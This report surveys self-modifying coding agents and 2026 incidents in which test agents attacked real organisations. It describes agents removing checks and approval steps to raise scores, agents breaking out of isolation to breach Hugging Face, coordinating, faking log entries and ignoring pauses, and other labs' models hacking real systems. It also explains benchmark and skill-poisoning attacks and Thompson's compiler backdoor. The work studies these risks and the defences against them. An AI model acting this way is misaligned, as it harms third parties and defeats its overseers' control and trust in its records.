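These calculations illustrate the pressure, but nobody has measured how quickly real safety code disappears this way. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in the agents their system produced. But Agent 114 got the top score because of an edit that disabled a check.

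Each change can also look reasonable by itself. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes an agent that makes three changes to its harness. It edits a test to accept incomplete work, gives a new tool permission to write, and then disables the approval step for that tool. The paper calls this "progressive envelope degradation", where the envelope is the set of limits around the model.

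For example, the agent that files expense claims relaxes the test that rejects claims without receipts, because one supplier never issues them. It then lets a new banking tool prepare payments, which saves the user some typing. The tool asks for approval dozens of times a day and the user always agrees, so the agent removes the approval step. It can now pay an incomplete claim without anyone checking. A reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one sees three small conveniences, so it helps to compare the current version with the original as well.

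Gertler and colleagues propose recording the harness's configuration at the start and end of each run, along with every important change in between. The record has to be stored where the agent can't change it. Protected storage doesn't guarantee that every change is recorded, so they also want someone to compare the record with the running configuration.

Another option, which Zhang and colleagues suggest, is to include safety in the score. Safety code would then be more likely to survive, but this approach again depends on a measure that an edit can defeat. They also raise the idea of a part that the agent can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. Their own sandbox and time limits worked a bit like this, because they were outside the code that the agents edited.

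### Three successors

Later systems search more efficiently or let the agent edit more of the process.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes how the system chooses parents. Wang and colleagues found that an agent's own benchmark score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. Their system instead pools the results of an agent and all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade:

clade score = tasks passed by the whole clade / tasks attempted by the whole clade.

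Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tasks and its children pass 60 of 180, while agent B passes 24 of 60 and its children pass 102 of 180. Although A scores higher than B individually, the system will usually build on B because its clade score is 52.5%, compared with 37.5% for A. The clade score's correlation with the success of later descendants was at least 0.63, compared with at most 0.44 for the older methods.

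On SWE-bench, the best agent scored 56.67%, compared with 53.33% for the better of two earlier systems, and took less than half the computing time. If those scores come from the usual set of 60 tasks, the lead is only two tasks, so the time saving is the more convincing result.

In the DGM, a fixed procedure written by people turns failures into requests for improvement. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) puts this procedure inside the code that the agent can edit. The agents added a performance tracker and a memory of which changes had worked. Agents that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots then switched to grading answers to mathematics Olympiad problems, and after 50 rounds they had produced graders that scored 0.63. The original agent's median result was still zero, at first because it didn't put its answers in the required format.

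Most of this advantage was a head start, because after 200 rounds of the full system, runs that began with the original agent scored 0.61 and runs that began with the experienced ones scored 0.64, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But letting an agent edit its improvement procedure also means a bad change can have wider effects, because it can affect how the agent makes every later change. In the main experiments, the agents still couldn't alter how the system scored or selected them.

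The third successor, *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), lets the editor compare an agent's attempts at two tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. The DGM looks at one failed task at a time, which makes it hard to tell a real weakness from a chance failure. With the small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, comparing attempts raised the score on a set of Polyglot tasks from 50.8% to 93.2%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9% with the same number of tests and edits.

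The harness evolved on Polyglot also raised the same model's score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, from 16.7% to 26.7%, while the Huxley-Gödel version lowered it to 13.3%. The researchers acknowledge that they could do only a few repeat runs. They also warn that a bad edit can persist in an agent's descendants. Comparisons between family lines could in principle also spread the edit from one line to another, if other agents learned from the example of a version like agent 114.

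The systems so far have all used a fixed judge. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, described in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), instead improves its agents and their evaluators together, with some reliable checks as an anchor. A panel of AI judges accepted 1.78 to 1.86 times as many papers from its paper-writing agents. Such a system depends heavily on the reliable checks, because without them an agent and an evaluator could drift towards the same mistake. Fixed benchmarks have a weakness too, since an attacker may be able to poison them, as the next section explains.

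### Ouroboros: a stop command outside the agent

Most of these systems ran in laboratories for days or weeks, but Ouroboros, an open-source agent, edits its own harness while it works for real people. Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues followed one copy, called Hope, for 161 days up to 6 August 2026 (*Ouroboros*, 2026). Hope made 1,085 changes to itself and exchanged messages with about 3,600 people through channels such as Telegram, email and voice calls. Its models cost $110,600 to run.

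People could suggest changes, but Hope decided which ones to make. When users pointed out that it sometimes sent the same message twice, it traced the fault and added a check for duplicates. It also found by itself that its reviews of its own code were failing because they contained too much text, and rewrote the code that assembled them.

Ouroboros separates the code that the agent can change from the supervisor program that starts and stops the agent. If the operator types `/panic`, the supervisor reads the command before the agent does and ends all the agent's processes. The operator can also restore an earlier version. A spending limit is also outside the agent, and the agent's ordinary tools can't raise it.

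Several language models review changes to the agent's own code. The harness takes a digital fingerprint of the proposed change before and after the review, so the agent can't get one version approved and save another. The reviewers judge changes against a written constitution, which is protected from ordinary edits. The operator chooses how much else the agent may alter, and the most permissive mode allows changes to other protected files if they pass review.

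The reviewers recently blocked 63.5% of attempts, but the agent can revise a blocked change and try again. If a panel wrongly passes a harmful change one time in ten, and its errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of five attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Razzhigaev and colleagues also note that the reviewing models may miss the same problems as the agent. This is a good reason to have a stop command that doesn't depend on the review.

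The researchers report no case in which the agent resisted shutdown. That is reassuring, but the evidence comes from one deployment, and they describe no test in which resisting would have helped the agent. In one episode, almost all of the agent's unsaved code disappeared, and rescue code in the harness started up before the operator reset the system. Code that preserves an agent's work is useful, but the separation matters because a later version might preserve that work against the operator's wishes. The researchers conclude that the supervisor must always be able to overrule it.

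The separation also depends on the sandbox. In some early benchmark runs, Ouroboros inherited the operator's home directory and could put files on the real desktop. The researchers corrected the folder settings but say complete isolation needs a stronger sandbox. An agent that could reach the supervisor's files might be able to edit the stop command.

Ouroboros scored 90.69% on OSWorld-Verified with Claude Opus 5, slightly above the previous best of 90.19%. The researchers had switched off self-modification for that test, so the score measures a finished harness, not an agent that improves as it works.

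### How much a fixed model limits the gains

One objection is that the DGM can't improve very much while its model's weights stay the same. A better editor helps the model use its existing abilities, but it doesn't enable the model to understand problems that were beyond it. Zhang and colleagues accept that the DGM is limited by its underlying model.

The Polyglot results support the objection. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the starting agent's score from 14.2% to 32.0%, slightly higher than the score the whole evolutionary run reached. With the stronger model, the evolved harness added almost nothing to that score.

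On SWE-bench, by contrast, switching from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not improve the starting agent, whose score went from 20.0% to 19.0%, but the newer model scored 59.5% in the evolved harness. The starting harness had evidently limited the newer model's performance. Gertler and colleagues cite a similar gap between human-designed harnesses. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2% of a set of mobile programming tasks with one harness and 12% with another.

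The Mendel Gödel Machine's rise from 50.8% to 93.2% shows that the limit can be far above the starting point. But much of that gain may come from ability the model already had but a crude harness failed to use, and the amount of such ability is limited. A runaway process would need each improvement to make the next one easier. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that *Hyperagents* doesn't establish this. With a fixed model, the gains seem more likely to shrink.

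But the model may not stay fixed. Razzhigaev and colleagues warn that an agent able to choose its own model provider could switch to a stronger model, or one that refuses less, by changing a setting, so they treat that choice as a change that needs auditing. The DGM paper suggests letting a future version rewrite its own training program, which would allow it to change the model's weights as well as its code.

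The limit on ability also does little to prevent the loss of safety code. An agent may need a better model to solve a harder programming problem, but it may be able to remove an approval step by deleting a single line. Agent 114, for example, defeated its detector using a model from 2024.

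## Poisoned benchmarks and skills: attacks on agents that improve themselves

Agent 114 defeated its detector with no attacker involved. But an attacker can exploit the same process by choosing what an agent learns from, so that the agent makes the harmful change itself. Researchers tested this in two experiments in 2026, one with poisoned benchmarks and one with poisoned skills.

### Thompson's compiler

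The idea is older than language models. A compiler turns the source code that people write into the binary code that a computer runs, and the compiler for the language C is itself a C program. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how to hide a backdoor in it in his Turing Award lecture (Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*). It takes three steps:

1. Change the compiler so that, whenever it compiles the program that checks login passwords, it adds a second password known to the attacker.
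2. Change it again so that, whenever it compiles a new copy of itself, it inserts both changes.
3. Compile and install this version, then delete both changes from the source code.

Anyone who reads the source now finds nothing wrong, but a compiler built from it still contains the backdoor. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

Thompson actually built the backdoor. According to research!rsc's *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), he had finished it by June 1975, in 99 lines of code and a short script. One group at Bell Labs installed the altered compiler and noticed that it grew each time it compiled itself.

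David A. Wheeler's dissertation, presented on the page *trusting trust*, describes a defence called diverse double-compiling. The defender compiles the compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler bit by bit. This doesn't work for agents, because a language model given the same request twice may write two different programs.

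### A benchmark that only insecure code can pass

*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) replaces the compiler with a self-modifying coding agent. The attacker controls only the benchmark, including its scoring, and can't change the agent, its harness or its model. The attacker might publish a new benchmark or circulate an altered copy of a well-known one.

The main benchmark had five small programming tasks that involved fetching a web page over a secure connection. A program normally checks the site's certificate to confirm that it has reached the real site. The test servers all presented certificates that failed this check, so only programs that skipped it passed. Programmers sometimes skip the check for good reasons, for example on an internal server, so the benchmark doesn't look obviously malicious. An agent that learns to skip it everywhere leaves its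 users' connections open to interception.

The researchers tested the Darwin Gödel Machine, its successor Hyperagents, and SICA (the Self-Improving Coding Agent), which rewrites its coder's instructions. After four to twelve generations, they ran each evolved agent three times on each of ten ordinary tasks with valid certificates.

| System and model | Insecure solutions out of 30, first run | Second run |
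|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (altered), Qwen3.5-397B | 30 | 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (altered), gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (altered), Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| SICA, Qwen3.5-397B | 30 | 30 |
| SICA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | not run |
| Hyperagents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | 30 |

Agents that evolved on a clean version of the benchmark wrote no insecure solutions.

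A large caveat to the Darwin Gödel Machine results is that Roesner and Kohno changed the system's prompt, which their attacker couldn't do. The original prompt asks for general improvements and discourages fixes for particular tasks, and in early trials it never produced the kind of tool the attack needs. The attacks on SICA and Hyperagents needed no prompt change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted the attack in the Darwin Gödel Machine but not in SICA or Hyperagents, so a good model isn't enough if the harness rewards the wrong thing.

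The agents also applied the lesson too broadly. Under SICA, Sonnet wrote itself an instruction allowing it to skip the check "when needed", then skipped it on every test task. When the connection was a minor part of a different job, such as looking up a city's coordinates, the successfully poisoned agents still wrote insecure code in 10 to 15 of 15 attempts.

All thirty of the thirty solutions came from one evolved agent, so it is better to count evolutions. In the unmodified systems, the attack worked in five out of five evolutions, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 55% (at 95% confidence). Success also depended on the flaw being taught. A benchmark that taught agents to accept signed data without checking the signature produced insecure code in 15 to 43 of 48 attempts, depending on the system. Attempts to teach a hidden backdoor mostly failed, because the models treated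 it as a quirk of that one task. The attack seems to work best with bad habits that programmers already have.

### Reviewers that approved the change

SICA has three language-model reviewers that examine every proposed change. In the Qwen runs, all three endorsed skipping the check unconditionally. In the Sonnet run, the agent called its own rule a "security anti-pattern" and proposed softening it, but the reviewers asked only for simpler guidance, and the rule remained.

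Roesner and Kohno then added a security reviewer with instructions to veto unsafe changes. At first it approved the rule, partly because a strict check would fail the benchmark, and half of the resulting test solutions were insecure. In the next generation it objected, and all the test solutions were safe.

To find out whether the habit would fade, the researchers let one poisoned agent from each system keep evolving on other benchmarks.

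| Benchmark used afterwards | Darwin Gödel Machine (altered) | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean version of the same tasks | 28 of 30 insecure | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| General security benchmark | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Benchmark that penalises this exact flaw | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The clean version of the benchmark didn't help because an agent that skips certificate checks does just as well when every certificate is valid. Designing the benchmark that did help required knowing what the poison was. Even with that benchmark, only Hyperagents deleted the bad instruction. SICA made the instruction conditional, and the Darwin Gödel Machine built a safe tool but kept the unsafe one.

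Roesner and Kohno advise developers to ask for general improvements, mention security explicitly, and pair any outside benchmark with an internal one that rewards secure code. They also recommend scanning both the benchmark and the evolved agent, having people supervise, and considering a security veto that ignores the benchmark score. Scanning should work well against this attack because the poisoned agents kept their harmful instructions and tools in readable files, whereas Thompson's source code looked clean.

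### Skills that the agent copies

An attacker can compromise an agent more easily through a skill library. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can publish skills but knows nothing about the victim's model, prompts or tasks.

Their agent worked on 153 real software problems with a library that started with 232 harmless skills and eight planted ones. For each problem, the harness showed the agent the five stored skills whose descriptions matched best. The agent then wrote a new skill, which was added to the library. Each planted skill did a useful job but also contained code to steal secrets such as access keys, wrapped in what looked like compulsory boilerplate. The agent could read these skills but not run them. It used them as templates and copied the harmful code into its own work, which it then ran in a sandbox with fake secrets.

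| Model | New skills with the copied pattern (% of tasks) | Same measure, harmless control (%) | Rate five rounds after removal (first round = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.8 | 13.7 | 2 |
| Devstral-Small-2 | 37.3 | 11.8 | 92 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 36.6 | 4.6 | 197 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.5 | 2.0 | 119 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3 | 0.7 | 50 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.3 | 2.0 | 3 |

In the control, the researchers removed both the boilerplate and the harmful code, so its rates show how often the measure flags harmless code. The attack's effect is the difference between the attack and control rates, 18 to 32 percentage points.

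Each agent wrote 31 to 64 malicious skills. Including the eight the attacker had planted, the total was 4.9 to 9.0 times the original number. In a library that many people use, another user's agent could copy any of these skills. But Wu and colleagues measured growth in one agent's library at a time, so the multiples don't show how fast an infection would spread between users.

A single planted skill infected 19.6% of DeepSeek's tasks. Descriptions tailored to one type of task raised the highest rate to 86.7%, for Qwen3, but that is 13 of 15 tasks, compared with seven in the control. The researchers also argue that agents copy malicious code even without any boilerplate, because DeepSeek's rate was still 11.1% without it. This is weak evidence, since DeepSeek scored 13.7% in the control, which had no malicious code to copy.

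### After the planted skills are gone

Removing a malicious package normally stops new infections from it. To test whether the same is true of skills, Wu and colleagues deleted the planted skills after the first round and ran five more, each time replacing half of the library with skills the agent had just written. With no attacker present, Qwen3's rate rose to 68% of tasks, while DeepSeek's and MiniMax's fell almost to zero (last column of the table).

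The researchers explain this with a formula like the one for epidemics. The average number of new infected skills that each infected skill produces per round is

*ρ* = *c* × *q* × *φ*,

where *q* is the number of tasks in which the agent retrieves the skill, *c* is the chance that it copies what it retrieves, and *φ* is the share of new skills that stay in the library. If the agent retrieves a skill in four tasks, copies it 40% of the time and keeps half of the copies, *ρ* is 0.8 and the infection dies out. With six retrievals, *ρ* is 1.2 and it grows.

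DeepSeek copied more often than Gemma, but it wrote narrow tools that later tasks didn't need. It never retrieved one of its own infected skills in 765 opportunities. Qwen3 wrote general tools that kept matching new tasks. The formula is better as an explanation than as a forecast, since it predicted a *ρ* of 5.5 for DeepSeek, whose rate fell by more than half per round.

### Why checks on submitted code miss it

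In an ordinary supply-chain attack, someone slips harmful code into a package that others install. Defenders can scan the package, block its name and withdraw it. When the target is a self-improving agent, the trusted agent writes the code that runs and chooses its name, so a blocklist naming every planted skill caught none of the 275 copies. A standard code scanner caught 85% of them, but only 7% after a small rewrite. It also flagged 19% of the agents' clean skills. A poisoned benchmark can be harder still to block, because it needn't contain any code that attacks the victim.

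Some widely used software checks an agent's own work less strictly than a stranger's. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Lin, Deng and colleagues tested Hermes, a personal agent similar to OpenClaw. By default, Hermes didn't scan the skills it wrote for itself, and it saved all 40 of the researchers' test attacks as skills. When the same attacks went through the scanner, it blocked one. OpenClaw held all 40 for the user's approval, but that was in June, before it began applying learned changes immediately by default.

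Lin and colleagues also found that Hermes kept no record of where its skills came from. Provenance tracking would record what the agent was reading when it wrote each skill, so a user who discovered a malicious source could find everything written under its influence. In the EvoMAL experiment, the agent saw at least one planted skill in 78% of tasks, so the record would have flagged about 120 new skills, of which 31 to 64 were infected. Even a list that long is better than suspecting the whole library or deleting only the original malicious source.

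### The counter-prompt and quarantine

Wu and colleagues propose two defences. The first is the counter-prompt, a few lines in the agent's standing instructions that warn it about supposedly compulsory boilerplate and tell it to copy only what the task needs. This cut every model's rate on the main attack to 1.8% or less. The highest rate in any test was 6.7%, or one task out of 15. The agents also copied harmless helper functions less often, by up to 11.7 percentage points, but finished about as many tasks as before.

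The counter-prompt's wording has to be specific, because a general warning to be careful left DeepSeek's rate at about 30%. The counter-prompt also worked when the researchers disguised the boilerplate, but they didn't test an attacker who knows its exact text and designs a skill to get around it. An agent that can rewrite its own standing instructions could also delete the counter-prompt.

The second defence, quarantine, lets the agent retrieve only skills that a human or other trusted curator has signed. Anything the agent writes goes into a separate store that it can't search. Wu and colleagues prove that infected copies then can't spread unless someone forges a signature. Quarantine doesn't prevent the first theft, because the agent runs a new skill before storing it. When the researchers tried a filter that rejected infected skills as they were being saved, the harmful code had already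 run in 49 of 153 tasks.

The drawback is that the agent can't build on its own work until somebody reviews it, which removes much of the reason for having a self-improving agent. But the review needn't be perfect to stop an epidemic. If a curator wrongly approved one infected skill in twenty, the formula's highest estimate of *ρ*, for Qwen3, would fall from 7.3 to about 0.37.

### How realistic the attacks are

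The benchmark attack works only if the victim runs a self-modifying agent on the attacker's benchmark and then uses the result for real work. As far as Roesner and Kohno know, nobody uses the three systems they tested to write production code. Every task in their benchmark pushed the agent towards the same flaw, and they leave open whether a few poisoned tasks among hundreds of normal ones would have any effect. A developer who evolves agents on a well-known benchmark from its original source is at little risk from this version of the attack.

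Planting a skill is much easier, because public marketplaces accept contributions from strangers. An audit cited by Wu and colleagues found 157 deliberately malicious skills among 98,380, or about one in 630. In the experiment's library, the share was one in 30, and planted skills succeed more often when they compete with fewer others. The experiment also encouraged copying, because the agent had to write a new tool for every task and could use stored skills only as examples. OpenClaw writes skills less often, and its skills are mostly written instructions, which the study excludes. The reported rates are therefore probably higher than an ordinary user would face, although the copying also occurred in Claude Code and another widely used coding agent.

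Neither study reports a real attack of the kind it describes, and none appears to be publicly known. The malicious skills found so far do their damage when an agent runs them directly. An attack based on Thompson's idea did eventually occur outside the laboratory, though. In August 2009, researchers discovered a virus that infected a library used by the compiler for Delphi, a programming language. Schouwenberg (2009) explained in *How clean is clean?* that virtually every program built with an infected copy then carried the virus. According to *W32/Induc-A virus being spread by Delphi software houses*, the security company Sophos received more than 3,000 different infected programs in about a day and concluded that several software companies must have been infected for some time.

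## The Hugging Face incident: agents that left their test environment

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had hijacked the agents or told them to attack the company. OpenAI's technical report calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string called the flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It also gave some agents enough budget to work for days.

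Many of the tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimated that 30–40% of them were, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

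Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline, but the agents bypassed this isolation, reached the internet and found a place to leave each other messages. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Nine days to find the culprit

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first note for other agents |
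| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the notes, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the notes, and they decide not to stop the test |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shuts it down |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
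| 11 July | Agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to agents inside its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects them to the Hugging Face breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents were responsible |

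The agents ran code on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's live service. They gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

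Hugging Face noticed the attack first. OpenAI traced it to its own agents nine days after they ran their first commands at Hugging Face, and four days after Hugging Face's announcement. The alert that started OpenAI's investigation concerned the agents' later activity inside OpenAI, not the attack on Hugging Face. Staff then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the breach.

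### The agents already had the answers

The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the flag for any task within hours of finding each other. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check how they got the flag, which would have disqualified them. Media reports commonly described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers.

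The attack gained the agents nothing because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check they were trying to defeat. It was still objective hacking, like agent 114's removal of the markers.

About 1,200 agents used the message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE[big], handed out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents that had little budget left, persuading them to risk failing their own tasks by running experiments that would help the group. But agents also got in each other's way, and some ignored requests to pause.

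Many of the agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One agent noted that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one took this as authorisation. A confirmation policy wouldn't have helped much, because the agent did wait for approval but accepted it from another agent that had no right to give it. A few agents refused to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 on the board during the main attack joined in.

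At least a fifth of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained faked entries. The faked entries the investigators found were small tests. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people, but a faked record can mislead a human investigator too. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the faked entries in the records it gave the investigators, unless the company keeps those logs separately.

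The investigation was independent and OpenAI didn't pay for it, but OpenAI decided which dates and questions it covered and could redact non-public information. The three researchers had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. That model had taken part in the attack, and the researchers say they can't rule out that it misled them. The counts of agents and messages are probably about right, but the researchers are less sure of their descriptions of what the agents were thinking.

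### Score-chasing, weak containment or a warning

Wijk and colleagues' findings support the view that the agents were narrowly pursuing a score. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour. One agent that had to recreate a program broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Such cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. METR had separately found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more on software tests than any other publicly tested model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

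But some agents stopped working on their own tasks and instead collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group. Although pursuing a score can explain why they started, a goal that broadens like this is harder to predict from the task an agent receives.

Others see mainly a failure of containment. A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), about a later incident at that company, blames the industry's testing norms and calls for federal containment requirements. Plenty of evidence supports this view in OpenAI's case. The company had several warnings before July, and it didn't run its usual monitoring of agents' written reasoning on these tests. It says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But staff did get an alert on 27 June and let the test continue. Under OpenAI's new rules for the most severe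 alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A fast response matters because the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

OpenAI also found that the harness and standing instructions from its products, which are ordinary software and about a page of text, can make its agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test. But a hundredfold cut in 700 attackers would still leave about seven, and a single agent found the Hugging Face passwords that the others used.

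Inadequate containment only partly explains the incident, because the agents escaped their isolated environment through previously unknown flaws. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) as of security.

OpenAI also calls the incident a "warning shot" and expects other models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, calls it a major warning shot and possibly the last. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

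The incident happened under unusual conditions, which is a reason not to read too much into it. The agents had been told to hack something, their filters were off, and many had an impossible task and a huge budget. OpenAI's technical report describes the scenario as an outlier. But large budgets and broken tasks are common in training and testing, and users can set impossible tasks without knowing it. It is hard to infer from the incident how often an agent would attack someone during office work. But it is strong evidence that today's agents can carry out a long, coordinated intrusion that no person planned, which many people would have doubted a year earlier.

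### Anthropic, Meta, Google and the Medicare portal

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, and then searched about 481 million transcripts without finding another as serious.

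Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Early on, it had written that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then decided that the internet was fake, partly because the computer's calendar showed the year 2026.

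In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had a false belief about where they were. It partly withdrew this view in September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Mythos 5 barely changed its behaviour when the evidence that the systems were real was made clearer, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task.

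Another Claude model, which had not been released, stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real. Anthropic first took this as a hopeful sign, but the model kept attacking in most reruns. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The biased reasoning also makes monitoring less reliable. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing was real.

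Those four incidents don't include one that AISI reported in August from its tests of Mythos 5. In that case, the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had also hacked a company during a test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes this to a configuration error too. The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026) reports that Irregular, the contractor that had built Anthropic's tests, called it exactly the same fault and said the model hadn't escaped from a sandbox. The Meta and Anthropic cases therefore show how one contractor's mistake can affect several developers, but they aren't independent evidence that containment fails often.

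Google's Gemini broke into three companies, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it found in a public repository. According to Google, it stopped each time after working out that the company was real. Willison, citing the Wall Street Journal, notes that Google knew about the break-ins in July but didn't disclose them until the newspaper asked in September. Google's reason was that the model had caused no harm. If companies disclose only the cases they consider harmful, outsiders can't tell how often models stop in time.

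In another case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, OpenAI contacted the company as soon as it suspected its own agents and disclosed the incident publicly the next day.

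### The honeypot test

After the July incident, OpenAI built a test to find out whether newer models would behave the same way. It took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and hid a second copy of the flag, called the honeypot, in a neighbouring system that the agent had no permission to attack. Reaching the honeypot takes about as much work as one of the easier ExploitGym tasks. A well-behaved agent should leave it alone, however often it fails at its assigned task.

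GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards in OpenAI's products, went beyond its target in 48% of cases, according to OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra. The OpenAI system card gives 55.4% for Sol at maximum reasoning effort. The difference may be due to effort level, which the launch page doesn't specify. Astra never attacked the honeypot, and it solved 1.3% of the tasks legitimately.

OpenAI warns that the zero doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world. The test covers only two planted services in unusually hard hacking challenges. OpenAI says it didn't train Astra on copies of the test, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Astra's written reasoning often discussed how the test would judge it, especially whether the task was deliberately impossible, so the zero may be partly because Astra recognised the test.

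In a related test, OpenAI let agents find a simulated message board full of improper instructions. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% of runs and never followed the instructions.

In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked outside software in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, and in two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, so AISI doesn't know whether Astra would attack real targets as readily.

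The drop from 60 to two suggests that testers should always include a sentence saying which systems are off limits. Anthropic hadn't done so in its prompts in any of its four incidents. But a clear rule isn't always enough. The ExploitGym instructions allowed agents to use only the intended weakness, and the agents in July spent days trying to get around that rule.

### Governments respond

Platformer points out that OpenAI published far more than US law required. Alabama's attorney general still subpoenaed the company in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents. In her letter, Senator Blunt Rochester asked for federal testing standards, disclosure obligations and containment rules, so that the public would no longer depend on what companies choose to disclose.

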